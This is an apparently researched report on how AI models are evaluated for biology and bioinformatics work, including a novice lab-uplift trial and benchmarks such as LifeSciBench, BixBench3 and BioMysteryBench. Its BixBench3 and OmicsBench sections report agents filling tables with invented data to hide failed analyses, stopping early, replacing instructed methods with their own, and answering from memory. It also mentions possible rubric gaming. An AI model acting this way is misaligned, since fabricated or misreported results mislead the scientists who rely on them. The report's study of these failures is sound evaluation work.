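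The virologists were furthest off about how many novices would succeed, which suggests that experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks in which experts decide what counts as a practical obstacle. But the virologists also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their predicted ratio of 1.3 is close to the combined model's later estimate.

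### Wrong advice from older models

The models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The reanalysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked mainly at the DNA task, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the internet group.

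Before any bench work on this task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. Since only 12 of them finished the task, most appeared to have failed for lack of manual skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had the right materials, and 29 of those also had the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a success rate at the bench of 41%, about double the 21% calculated from the original 56.

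If the models had led all 60 people to the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. It still shows that better advice alone could have changed the result for this task.

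Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. This is good evidence that the trial's results are out of date, at least for the work done on a computer. However, SecureBio has an interest in this finding because it makes the benchmark whose practical value the trial had put in doubt.

### How the novices used the models

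Perhaps the models were good enough, but the novices didn't make full use of them. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. Judging by eye is a large part of laboratory work, and two-thirds of VCT's questions include a picture. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better without their users, which is consistent with this explanation.

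If too little use were the main problem, the people who used AI most should have done best. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI use and performance in the cell task. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the estimate was imprecise and people who struggle may ask for more help.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

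### What the virology test leaves out

The last explanation is that VCT measures something other than what the novices needed. Its questions start after a trained person has run an experiment, noticed a problem and described it in technical language. A novice may not notice the problem, or may not know which details matter. Hong and colleagues add that novices are ill-equipped to recognise a wrong answer, whereas an expert can discard it and ask again.

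The test and the trial also cover different subjects. SecureBio deliberately left general molecular and cell biology out of VCT, but those subjects made up much of the trial. The molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used is closer to the trial's DNA task, and novices with AI scored below the experts on it. The trial's outcome is less surprising in light of those results than in light of VCT's.

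All four explanations are probably true to some degree, and the trial can't separate their effects. The small number of successes is enough to explain why the main result was inconclusive. Wrong advice best explains why AI didn't help with the DNA task, because Rodriguez and colleagues could trace the errors person by person. There is only more indirect evidence for the other two explanations, which are how novices used the models and the gap between the test and real work.

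### Trials with newer models

Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the result was due to the models of 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for evidence about laboratory work and calls the evidence on such work mixed. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed lowered their expectations after seeing the results. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

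A new trial would need more people, more time or easier tasks to detect an effect more reliably. Measuring how far each person gets, as well as who finishes, would also help.

Governments would learn more about misuse from a repeat with novices than scientists would learn about research. Virologists are the natural users of the kind of advice VCT tests, because they can describe a failed experiment precisely and spot a bad suggestion. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had worked on the test whether a model as good as they were would speed up their research, and almost all expected large gains, though none was using AI at work at the time. In 2026, SecureBio's own biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, but that experts still had to make up for its limited judgement. These are opinions. A trial that gave trained virologists a current model and measured their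 results at the bench would be a much better test of whether the scores mean anything for research.

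## LifeSciBench: marking open-ended biology with rubrics

LifeSciBench is a benchmark of 750 biology tasks that OpenAI published in June 2026. Unlike questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, its tasks resemble requests to a colleague, such as to review a flawed analysis or judge whether a mouse study justifies developing a drug. The model writes a free-text answer, and a model grader marks it against a rubric that a scientist wrote for that task.

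GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, earned 57.6% of the available points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. Rubrics make it possible to mark this kind of work on a large scale. But the published examples show that a plan that would not work can pass under a rubric, and a sound answer can fail because the rubric's writer did not expect it.

### Why many biology questions have no single answer

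Biologists usually have to decide what to do next before the evidence is complete. A drug may have worked only in mice, or two measurements may conflict, and each follow-up experiment may take months. Competent scientists with the same data can reach different decisions because they weigh the risks differently.

The Context (2026) compares one LifeSciBench task to a real dispute over a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The manufacturer, Sarepta, had shown that patients' muscles made a shortened version of a missing protein, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Its outside advisers split 8 to 6, and a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers, who had rejected the therapy. An answer key with only one correct decision would mark at least six of the fourteen advisers wrong.

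A rubric avoids this problem by giving most of the points for what a good answer should consider, and only some for the conclusion.

### How OpenAI built the benchmark

OpenAI asked practising scientists what kinds of work they did most often and sorted the replies into seven workflows: handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, troubleshooting and planning, judging clinical relevance, and communication. The tasks also cover seven domains, including genomics, medicinal chemistry and clinical science.

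According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), 79% of the tasks need several steps of reasoning, and 53% come with at least one file, such as an image, a spreadsheet or raw sequencing data. The 173 authors wrote 19,020 criteria in total. Each task went through at least two rounds of expert review and needed either an answer that reviewers could verify or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field.

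The 90% rule makes the marking fairer but narrows what the benchmark can test. Only 57% of the FDA's advisers voted with the majority, for example. A task about a case that divides experts this much can pass review only if they agree on what a good answer should discuss, even if they disagree about the conclusion.

A separate group of 453 reviewers then rated the finished tasks. 98.3% of the reviewers agreed that the tasks were realistic, and 96.6% that they were strong test questions. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work. They are weaker evidence that the rubrics are right, because reviewers can miss errors, as FrontierMath's reviewers did when they approved many problems with faulty answers. Liu and colleagues don't report how experts score on the tasks, so we don't know how many a working scientist would pass.

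### Marking an answer about an Alzheimer's drug

One published task concerns PILRA, a protein on immune cells, including microglia, the immune cells of the brain. People with a less active version of PILRA have a lower risk of Alzheimer's disease, so a drug that blocks the protein might also protect against the disease. Researchers tested a blocking antibody in mice that had weakened immune systems and carried transplanted human microglia. Brain inflammation fell, and more microglia moved towards the protein plaques typical of Alzheimer's. The task is to judge whether these results are enough proof of concept for the drug, and to identify the main limitations of the mouse model.

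Suppose a model gives this answer:

*No. The mice have weakened immune systems, so they tell us little about immune cells outside the brain, and the results mainly show what the drug does to microglia. The mice also lack some of the brain inflammation seen in Alzheimer's. In the rest of the body PILRA restrains inflammation, and the study can't show whether any dose would be both safe and effective.*

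The rubric has eleven criteria worth 72 points in total. A grader might mark the answer as follows.

| What the answer should say | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| The study is not enough to show proof of concept | 5 | 5 |
| The mice can't show the role of immune cells outside the brain | 5 | 5 |
| They lack some of the brain inflammation of Alzheimer's | 5 | 5 |
| The model mainly shows effects on microglia | 9 | 9 |
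| It misses PILRA's role in restraining inflammation outside the brain | 9 | 9 |
| It can't show whether a safe and effective dose exists | 9 | 9 |
| PILRA elsewhere in the body may bind the antibody, so less reaches the brain | 9 | 0 |
| The model poorly represents how neurons and microglia interact | 8 | 0 |
| PILRA has opposite effects in microglia and outside the brain | 5 | 0 |
| PILRA limits the activity of several other kinds of immune cell | 4 | 0 |
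| PILRA affects T cells | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **72** | **42** |

The normalised score is 42 ÷ 72, or 0.58. The pass mark is 70%, which is 51 points here, so the answer fails. A lenient grader might decide that the last sentence also covers PILRA's opposite effects, but that would raise the total only to 47. One more sentence, saying that PILRA elsewhere in the body might soak up the antibody, would add 9 points to the original 42, enough to pass.

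The direct answer to the question is worth only 5 of the 72 points, so a response that raised every limitation but wrongly concluded the evidence was sufficient could still score 93%.

### Why a score of 0.576 goes with a pass rate of 36.1%

The overall score is the average of the normalised scores, while the pass rate is the share of tasks on which a model scored at least 0.7. A model that scored 0.58 on every task, as in the example, would have an overall score of 0.58 and a pass rate of zero. Scoring exactly 0.7 on about 82% of the tasks and zero on the rest would give nearly the same overall score, 0.576, but a pass rate of about 82%.

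GPT-Rosalind's results are between these extremes. If it averaged 0.85 on the tasks it passed, it must have averaged about 0.42 on the others. On 109 tasks, it usually earned at least half the points but passed fewer than one attempt in five.

Whether partial credit makes sense depends on the task. A review that finds four of the six flaws in a study is useful. But another task asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA through short matching ends. The rubric gives 6 points out of about 100 for each of these ends on the primers, the short strands used to copy the pieces. A plan with one wrong end could score over 90% and pass, even though that mistake can stop the pieces from joining correctly.

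### What the models scored

| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.399 | 13.0% |

Across 750 tasks, GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to be sampling error, but chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The ranking also varies by task. Gemini scored highest on 214, many of them difficult tasks that required an exact output or reasoning about sequences and structures.

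GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those with files or web links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%, so the specialised model's lead is much larger on text-only tasks. OpenAI reports that models struggle to extract information from complex figures and large sequence files, but the two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. Giving models the same tasks with the relevant facts already extracted would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty reading the files.

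GPT-Rosalind also did poorly on tasks that required exact answers. It passed 14.8% of the tasks that required a number and 24.0% of those that required a sequence or chemical structure, compared with 57.7% of tasks about clinical relevance. Some of this gap comes from the marking, because a small calculation error can lose most of the points, while an essay can earn points in many ways.

No model passed any attempt at 171 of the tasks, or 22.8%. Liu and colleagues treat these as room for improvement, but some may have faulty rubrics. As on Humanity's Last Exam, faulty tasks would be concentrated among the unsolved ones. If 5% of all the tasks had rubrics that no good answer could satisfy, those tasks would make up 22% of the 171, so experts should check the unsolved tasks first.

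Newer scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol without specifying whether these are average scores or pass rates. Compared with GPT-Rosalind, the two models are only two or three points ahead if these are average scores, but pass about two-thirds more tasks if they are pass rates. A footnote also calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", which may be a different selection of tasks.

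### Who applies the rubric

GPT-5.5 marks the answers, as OpenAI's Joy Jiao explains in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, an interview with Buntz (2026). The model therefore graded its own answers, along with those of two other OpenAI models and two competitors.

Because the grader decides each criterion separately, a good general impression counts for less than it would in a single overall mark. Some criteria, such as whether a DNA end reads AAGC, leave almost no room for judgement. For others, the grader must decide whether a loosely worded sentence makes the right point, as in the PILRA example.

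Studies of proof grading found that models can be biased for or against answers from their own company's models, so the direction of any bias here is hard to guess. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini is only 0.4 points out of 100, so a slight bias could reverse it. Bias would have a larger effect on pass rates than on average scores. GPT-Rosalind's average was 5.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's, and its pass rate was 10.4 points higher. By that ratio, a grader that scored a model three points too high would raise the model's pass rate by about five points.

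Liu and colleagues report that independent experts marked a sample of answers with the same rubrics. The team compared the experts' marks with the automated ones, including how often they agreed on a pass, but the preprint gives no figures. Publishing them would be the easiest way to increase confidence in the scores.

### Long answers and unexpected answers

According to the preprint, rubric criteria can reward or penalise an answer, but every criterion shown in the six published examples only adds points. With criteria like these, an answer that lists ten correct limitations of a study and ten wrong ones can score as high as an answer that lists only the ten correct ones, though a scientist would much prefer the second.

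The rubric for the cervical cancer task even rewards going beyond the instructions. The task asks for the "1–2 most promising" targeted therapies, but the rubric gives points for naming five drug targets. One target and its statistics are worth 9 points, and if the other four are worth the same, the rubric totals 100. An answer that follows the instructions, chooses the author's two preferred targets and gets everything else right would then score 73 and just pass. An answer that recommends two of the other targets would score around 50 and fail, although the rubric calls those targets potentially useful.

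Sound answers can also lose points when the rubric's author didn't think of them. In the PILRA task, a reviewer could fairly object that the reported results include no measure of memory or behaviour, but no criterion covers this. Another task, a review of a study on chemical tags on DNA, gives 10 of its 68 points for recommending a particular quality-control method, pOOBAH, so a reviewer who suggested an equally good alternative would lose those points. Experts who check a rubric by starting from the author's list can easily miss such gaps, as FrontierMath's reviewers missed errors in worked solutions. Asking several experts to answer the task before they see the rubric would probably reveal more of them.

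A developer could exploit the rubrics by training a model to add every caveat that a reviewer might want. GPT-Rosalind's results are partly consistent with this. It scored 44.8% on tasks that require handling uncertainty and caveats, compared with 29.3% for GPT-5.5, but was barely better than GPT-5.5 at building exact constructs such as DNA sequences. Better scientific judgement would also produce this pattern, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that it trained the model to satisfy rubrics.

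Penalizing false claims and limiting the length of answers would make the benchmark harder to game. OpenAI adjusts for length in its results on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, but mentions no such adjustment for LifeSciBench.

### FrontierScience, an earlier rubric benchmark

OpenAI had already tried rubrics in FrontierScience, a benchmark of physics, chemistry and biology that it released in December 2025. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two public sets. The Olympiad set has 100 short-answer questions written by former medallists and coaches of science olympiad teams. The Research set has 60 tasks written by scientists, each with a 10-point rubric and a pass mark of 7.

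GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on Olympiad, and the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on Research. The Research set has only 60 tasks, so the 95% interval for a score of 25% runs from about 16% to 37%, which is too wide to distinguish models unless their scores are far apart.

The rubrics in FrontierScience allow half points, which sometimes reward vague answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) shows a graded response to a question about a nickel-containing dye. The response earned 2.5 of the 6 points shown. It got one full point for explaining that the traditional method makes the molecule in a single step and so limits how chemists can vary it, but this explanation was largely given in the question. The rest came from three half points for general remarks that did not connect the measurements to the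 molecule's electronic structure.

GPT-5 graded the answers and was told to treat the rubric as correct even where it seemed wrong, so a good answer could lose marks because of a bad rubric. The guidelines for task writers required human and model marks to be within half a point of each other overall. Wang and colleagues report no meaningful difference between human and model marks, but again give no figures.

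FrontierScience also has no expert baseline. A plasma physicist told TIME that an analysis similar to one of the tasks had taken about three weeks, and that such questions took up 5–10% of the physicist's working time. This suggests that the tasks are realistic but cover only a small part of the job. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, expected its scores to correlate highly with those on existing benchmarks and to reveal little about when models would become useful for research.

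### OpenAI's models on OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI has a commercial interest in LifeSciBench's results because it sells GPT-Rosalind to research organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) explains that the company designed the benchmark to measure and improve that model. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind's winning score about two weeks before it published the benchmark's methods.

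A company that uses a benchmark to guide development will tend to improve on that benchmark first, even if it never trains on the tasks. This may partly explain GPT-Rosalind's lead over Gemini and Grok. A company's choice of tasks can also disadvantage its own models. For FrontierScience, OpenAI discarded or rewrote tasks that its internal models did well on, so Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be somewhat biased against OpenAI's models.

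The June comparison on LifeSciBench included models from Google and xAI but none from Anthropic. OpenAI later explained that Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions, presumably because of Anthropic's biological safeguards. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a comparison of ability, though a scientist choosing a model would want to know the refusal rate. The explanation doesn't cover Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which appear elsewhere in the same set of results but have no LifeSciBench score, so the newer LifeSciBench figures compare OpenAI's models only with each other.

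Outsiders can check very little of this. The preprint includes only six of the 750 tasks, gives complete rubrics for two of them, and provides no files to analyse. Liu and colleagues note that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit further release. The experts who wrote the tasks are anonymous at the request of the company that recruited them, and GPT-Rosalind is available only to organisations OpenAI approves. FrontierScience is much more open, since anyone can inspect its 60 public research tasks and rubrics. Making them public creates a risk of contamination, which OpenAI tries to track with several hundred questions it keeps private.

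Jiao told Buntz that OpenAI would put portions of LifeSciBench on independent leaderboards so that other companies could use it. Competitors could then test their own models under the same conditions. Testing the rubrics would require scientists from outside OpenAI to answer a sample of the tasks and have their answers marked the same way as the models'.

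## BixBench3 and BioMysteryBench: analysing real biological data

BixBench3 and BioMysteryBench are benchmarks that test how well AI agents analyse data from real biological experiments. An agent is a model that can run programs, install software and decide what to do next. The correct answer in BixBench3 is what a published study reported, while in BioMysteryBench it is an already known fact about the samples, such as which gene a laboratory had disabled.

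In August 2026 the best model reproduced 48% of the results in BixBench3. On BioMysteryBench the leading models answer about 80% of the questions, including some that every expert who tried them got wrong. The tasks differ in length and difficulty, and part of the gap probably also comes from the ground truth, because an agent's sound analysis can still disagree with the published one.

### From questions to datasets

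LAB-Bench (2024) and its successor LABBench2 (2026) test everyday research skills, such as finding results in the literature, correcting laboratory procedures and working with DNA sequences. Some questions are nearly impossible without tools. The DeepAutonomy team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on 86 LABBench2 questions that require looking things up in biological databases. GPT-5.5 answered 8% on its own and 37% inside a harness that could search databases and run code.

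The original BixBench (2025), from FutureHouse, moved from questions about biology to data analysis. It has 205 questions drawn from 61 analyses. The agent receives the data files, analyses them and gives a short answer, such as a number or the name of a gene. The DeepAutonomy harness got 79% right with GPT-5.4 but only 42% without its written guides to common analyses, so much of the score came from the guides rather than the model.

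Many of the BixBench questions were vague. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) examines a subset of 50 questions, 17 of which experts had revised. The revisions fixed 24 faults, 21 of them missing or unclear instructions. One question asked for a correlation without specifying whether to compare gene activity, changes in activity or p-values. Another did not specify whether the answer should be a decimal or a percentage. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* adds that some official answers depend on choices in the original author's code that the questions don't mention.

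### How BixBench3 works

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents far more instructions and work. It comes from Edison Scientific, a company that develops AI agents for science. Its tasks imitate a scientist who chooses the question and methods and delegates the analysis to an agent.

Each of the 20 tasks comes from one published study. The agent receives a research goal, the study's raw data, guidance on which programs and settings to use, and a list of files to produce. The raw data averages 67 GB per task, with a maximum of 241 GB. Across all tasks, the agent must produce 138 outputs, most of them large tables.

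The agent has 24 hours on a computer with 32 virtual processors. It can install standard software packages freely but must request anything else from the web, such as a reference genome. A second model reviews these requests and blocks access to the original paper or its processed results.

Experts did less of the work here than in most of the other evaluations. AI agents screened papers and drafted the tasks for people to review. Specialists then rated a sample of one model's outputs and suggested improvements to the instructions.

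### One task from raw data to score

Task 19 comes from a study of what happens when the worm *C. elegans* loses a gene called *tcer-1*. The researchers compared normal worms with two mutant strains, using three samples of each. They sequenced each sample's messenger RNA, which shows how active each gene is, and its small RNAs, which can switch genes off.

The agent starts with files of short sequences, called reads, and works through these steps:

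1. It removes poor-quality messenger RNA reads, matches the rest to the worm's genome and counts how many belong to each gene. It then adjusts the counts for differences in the amount of sequencing per sample.
2. It does much the same for the small RNAs, using a different program.
3. It compares each mutant strain with the normal worms to find which genes and small RNAs became more or less abundant.
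4. It lists those that changed at least twofold in the same direction in both mutants, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05.
5. It combines the two kinds of data to find genes whose small RNAs fell while their messenger RNA rose, or the reverse. These are the genes that the small RNAs may control.

The agent must save 14 tables along the way, and a program compares each one with the published version. For a table of counts, the program first checks how closely the rows and columns match using the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared entries divided by the total number of entries in the two lists. If the paper lists 100 genes and the agent lists 90, with 75 in common, F1 is 150 ÷ 190, or 0.79.

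The program then compares the numbers themselves using Lin's concordance coefficient:

2*s*ₓᵧ ÷ (*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the published and the agent's values, *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are their variances, and *s*ₓᵧ is their covariance. Concordance is 1 when the two sets of values are identical. If the agent's values were all double the published ones, an ordinary correlation would still be 1, but concordance would be lower. For example, it would be 0.67 if the published values had a standard deviation equal to their average.

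The output's score is the product of these measures. Suppose an agent's count table scores 0.95 for its rows, 1 for its columns and 0.9 for its numbers. The product is 0.86, above the pass mark of 0.8, so the table passes. With 0.84 for the numbers, the product would be just under 0.8 and the table would fail. An agent that passed 9 of the 14 tables would score 0.64 for the task.

### A strict pass mark

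To set the pass mark, experts compared 25 outputs from the model GLM 5.2 with the published versions and rated them from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences did not change the main interpretation. These outputs averaged a score of 0.80, so Koch and colleagues made that the pass mark.

An average is an odd choice of pass mark, because if the acceptable outputs' scores were spread evenly around 0.80, about half of them would fail. Multiplying the measures also penalises tables scored on several of them. A table that scores 0.92 on each of rows, columns and numbers gets 0.78 overall and fails. Some poor outputs may also pass, but the 48% figure probably underestimates how often the best model preserved a study's meaning.

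### Results and failures

Koch and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.48, Kimi K3 0.47, and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 each 0.46. With 20 tasks, these four scores are much too close to rank. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.00. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive cost $525, but spending more did not reliably improve the results.

Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.41, largely because it did not follow the required format on three tasks. In one, it renamed columns, so the grading program treated them as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have been level with GPT-5.6 Sol. In an automated analysis, the next program might not detect a renamed column that a colleague would quickly notice.

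Models did much worse on large datasets, averaging 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Some of this gap may be due to the limits on time and disk space rather than to the agents' judgement.

The effect of longer analyses is less clear. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors build up over many steps, and outputs three or more steps from the raw data did have the lowest average score, 0.24. If accumulating errors were the main problem, outputs one step away should have scored highest, but they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.44 for outputs two steps away. This may be because first-step outputs are often huge tables of counts, which could be harder to match than the conclusions drawn from them.

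GPT-5.5 read a record of each attempt and labelled what had gone wrong, choosing from ten types of failure. The types most typical of bad runs were quite basic:

- **Stopping early.** The agent ran out of time or declared the work finished before it had written every file. This was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group of attempts as overall.
- **Repeating a failed command.** The agent tried nearly the same thing again without working out why it had failed. None of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group did this.
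- **A broken setup.** The agent could not get a necessary program or reference file to work.
- **Invented data.** The agent filled a table with made-up or placeholder values, sometimes to hide an analysis that had failed.

GPT-5.5 could see each attempt's score, so it may have searched more closely for faults in low-scoring runs. Invented data is the most worrying of the four for a scientist, because plausible numbers are harder to notice than a missing table and can end up in a paper. Koch and colleagues require each agent to write a methods section that discloses skipped steps and failed commands, which a user can check first.

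### OmicsBench: one step at a time

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) also takes its answer key from published studies, but gives the agent one step at a time, as a scientist might in a long conversation.

| | BixBench3 | OmicsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 | 97 |
| Graded parts | 138 outputs | 662 steps |
| Largest dataset | 241 GB | 8.4 GB |
| Instructions | all at once | one step at a time |
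| Marking | pass or fail | partial credit |
| Best score | 0.48 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.57 (Claude Opus 5) |

In a second version of the test, the agent learned when an answer had scored below 0.7 and could try twice more. Claude Opus 5's score rose to 0.67, and every other agent's score rose by a similar amount. Shaked and Nagisetty treat these gains as an upper limit on how much feedback helps, because an agent that knows its answer is wrong can keep adjusting it until it passes. On multiple-choice steps, the agents tended to guess one option after another.

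The agents mostly finished their work but often didn't follow the instructions. The most common error was returning far too many or far too few results. Some agents replaced the stated rule for choosing genes with their own, for instance by testing only genes they had picked in advance as likely to matter. xAI's Grok 4.3 sometimes wrote whole answers from memory without analysing the data. Such answers could earn marks if the answer key was a published study in the model's training data.

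### A published analysis as the right answer

Analysts make many choices that could reasonably be made differently, such as which samples to discard, how to adjust the counts and where to set a threshold. Suppose a gene's activity rises 2.1-fold under one standard method of adjustment and 1.9-fold under another. With a twofold threshold, the gene appears on one analyst's list but not the other's, though neither has made a mistake.

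Conclusions can differ even more between studies. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works better in some patients than in others. A 2011 paper reported that a genetic variant predicted who would respond, and the result held in two groups of patients. A year later, a study of people at risk of diabetes found no effect. An analysis that pooled five groups then found a real but smaller effect. The three studies used different people, so the disagreement doesn't come only from how the data were analysed. Still, a benchmark built on any one of them would mark the other two conclusions wrong.

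BixBench3 deals with this by specifying which method the agent should use. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can follow a plan, not whether it can make one. Choosing a suitable method is a large part of a bioinformatician's job. The instructions also can't correct mistakes in the original study, so an agent that notices and fixes a mislabelled sample will lose marks.

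A score of 1 on BixBench3 therefore means perfect agreement with one team, and nobody knows how closely a second competent team would agree with the first. If two teams of bioinformaticians followed the same instructions and agreed on only 70% of the outputs, 48% would look much better. Koch and colleagues report no such comparison. Having a second team do even a few of the tasks would give a rough idea of the highest score to expect.

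### BioMysteryBench: facts about the samples

Anthropic avoided this problem by asking about things that did not depend on anyone's analysis. Experts took real datasets, removed the labels and asked the agent to work out what the labels had said. Typical questions are:

- Which gene did the laboratory disable in these samples?
- Which virus had infected this patient?
- Which of these samples come from the mother and father of the person in sample X?
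- Which human organ do these cells come from?

The laboratory knows which gene it disabled because it did so deliberately. In the virus question, a separate laboratory test confirmed the infection. The agent can use any method, since only the final answer is graded.

To find a disabled gene, for example, an agent might count the reads for each gene and look for one that is much less active in the treated samples. But disabling one gene changes the activity of many others, so the biggest drop may be a side effect. The agent then has to work out which single disabled gene would best explain the whole pattern of changes.

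These questions are somewhat artificial, because scientists usually know which gene they disabled and want to learn what it did. Others are closer to real needs, such as identifying an infection or checking family relationships to catch sample mix-ups. None tests whether an agent can draw a new biological conclusion, which is the purpose of most studies.

Grading the answers is relatively easy, though a virus or bacterium can have more than one name. *Scientific Agents* (2026) replaces the usual model grader with fixed rules, which had to accept "Ebola" for the abbreviation EBOV and an older name for a species of gut bacteria. It leaves out three questions because their answers are large tables that simple rules can't score reliably.

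### Questions that the experts failed

The answer here comes from the laboratory's records, so a question can be fair even if no person can solve it. If the answer came from an expert's analysis, the questions would be limited to ones that experts can solve.

Up to five specialists attempted each question. Anthropic called a question human-solvable if at least one of them got it right, and 76 qualified. No one solved another 27. Anthropic removed four of those as broken and called the other 23 human-difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company later removed nine more questions after outside feedback. The bottom row of the table combines the human-solvable and human-difficult sets.

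| | Questions in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Questions in July | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-solvable | 76 | 77.4% | 73 | 90.1% |
| Human-difficult | 23 | 23.5% | 17 | 49.4% |
| All | 99 | 65% | 90 | 82% |

Anthropic later removed six of the 23 difficult questions, which makes progress look faster than it was. In April the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30% of the 23, or about seven. If it never solved any of the six, its score on the other 17 would have been about 41%, and Opus 5's 49% would be an advance of about 8 percentage points, not 19. The 95% interval for Opus 5's score is also wide, from roughly 28% to 71%, because there are only 17 questions.

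Outside tests broadly confirm Anthropic's overall scores. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, reports 79% for Opus 5, close to the 82% that Anthropic's own figures imply. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, which may account for some of the difference. In November, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 80%. That lead amounts to little more than one question, and the strong results of a competitor's models suggest that the benchmark favours Anthropic's models little, if at all.

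Anthropic concludes that its models perform about as well as experts and sometimes outperform panels of five. The second claim is true but easy to misread, because the difficult questions are by definition those the panel failed to solve, so any model that solves one has beaten the panel. Some of these questions may also be only moderately hard. If each specialist had a 25% chance of solving a question, all five would fail about 24% of the time.

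A fairer comparison uses all 90 questions. At least one specialist solved 73 of them, or 81%, and Opus 5 solves about 82% in a single attempt. The model roughly matches the best answer from a panel of up to five people. This is more impressive than matching one expert, because a laboratory that asked five people would still have to work out which answer was right.

### Hard questions and unanswerable ones

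When nobody solves a question, it may be very hard, or the data may not contain the answer. Anthropic tried to rule out the second possibility by having each author submit a worked analysis showing that the relevant signal was in the data. But confirming an answer is much easier than finding one. An author who knows which gene the laboratory disabled can show that its activity fell, even if activity fell just as far in fifty other genes and nothing in the data identifies the disabled one.

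The removals suggest that this is a real problem. Anthropic has now removed ten of the 27 questions that the experts failed (37%), but only three of the 76 that at least one expert solved (4%). Humanity's Last Exam shows the same pattern, with faulty questions concentrated among those that nobody gets right.

If a model solves such a question, that is some evidence that the question is answerable, especially if the model solves it repeatedly. Anthropic ran each question five times and had Claude Mythos Preview analyse the results. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of the human-difficult questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. These percentages would fit nine human-difficult questions, of which the model solved four reliably and may have guessed four.

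Repeated success can also come from memory or from looking up the answer. The datasets are public, and the agents can search scientific databases, some of which hold the original records. Vals AI tells its model grader to watch for this kind of cheating and reports that it has found none.

The models' methods on difficult questions also suggest real ability. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised patterns that an expert would have to piece together from several databases. When it was unsure, it tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on.

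Vals AI found that the vast majority of models' failures are confident wrong answers, though OpenAI's models admit uncertainty more often than others. At an accuracy of 80%, about one confident answer in five is wrong. To help judge which answers to doubt, a scientist can run the analysis several times and compare the results. This is cheap, since GPT-6.1 Sol costs about 37 cents per question.

### GeneBench-Pro and simulated data

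The surest way to know the right answer is to create the data. GeneBench-Pro (2026) has 129 problems in genetics and medicine that use simulated datasets, some with deliberate errors. Koch and colleagues say each problem requires 3 to 13 statistical decisions that depend on earlier ones, with little guidance on method. Its makers estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours per problem.

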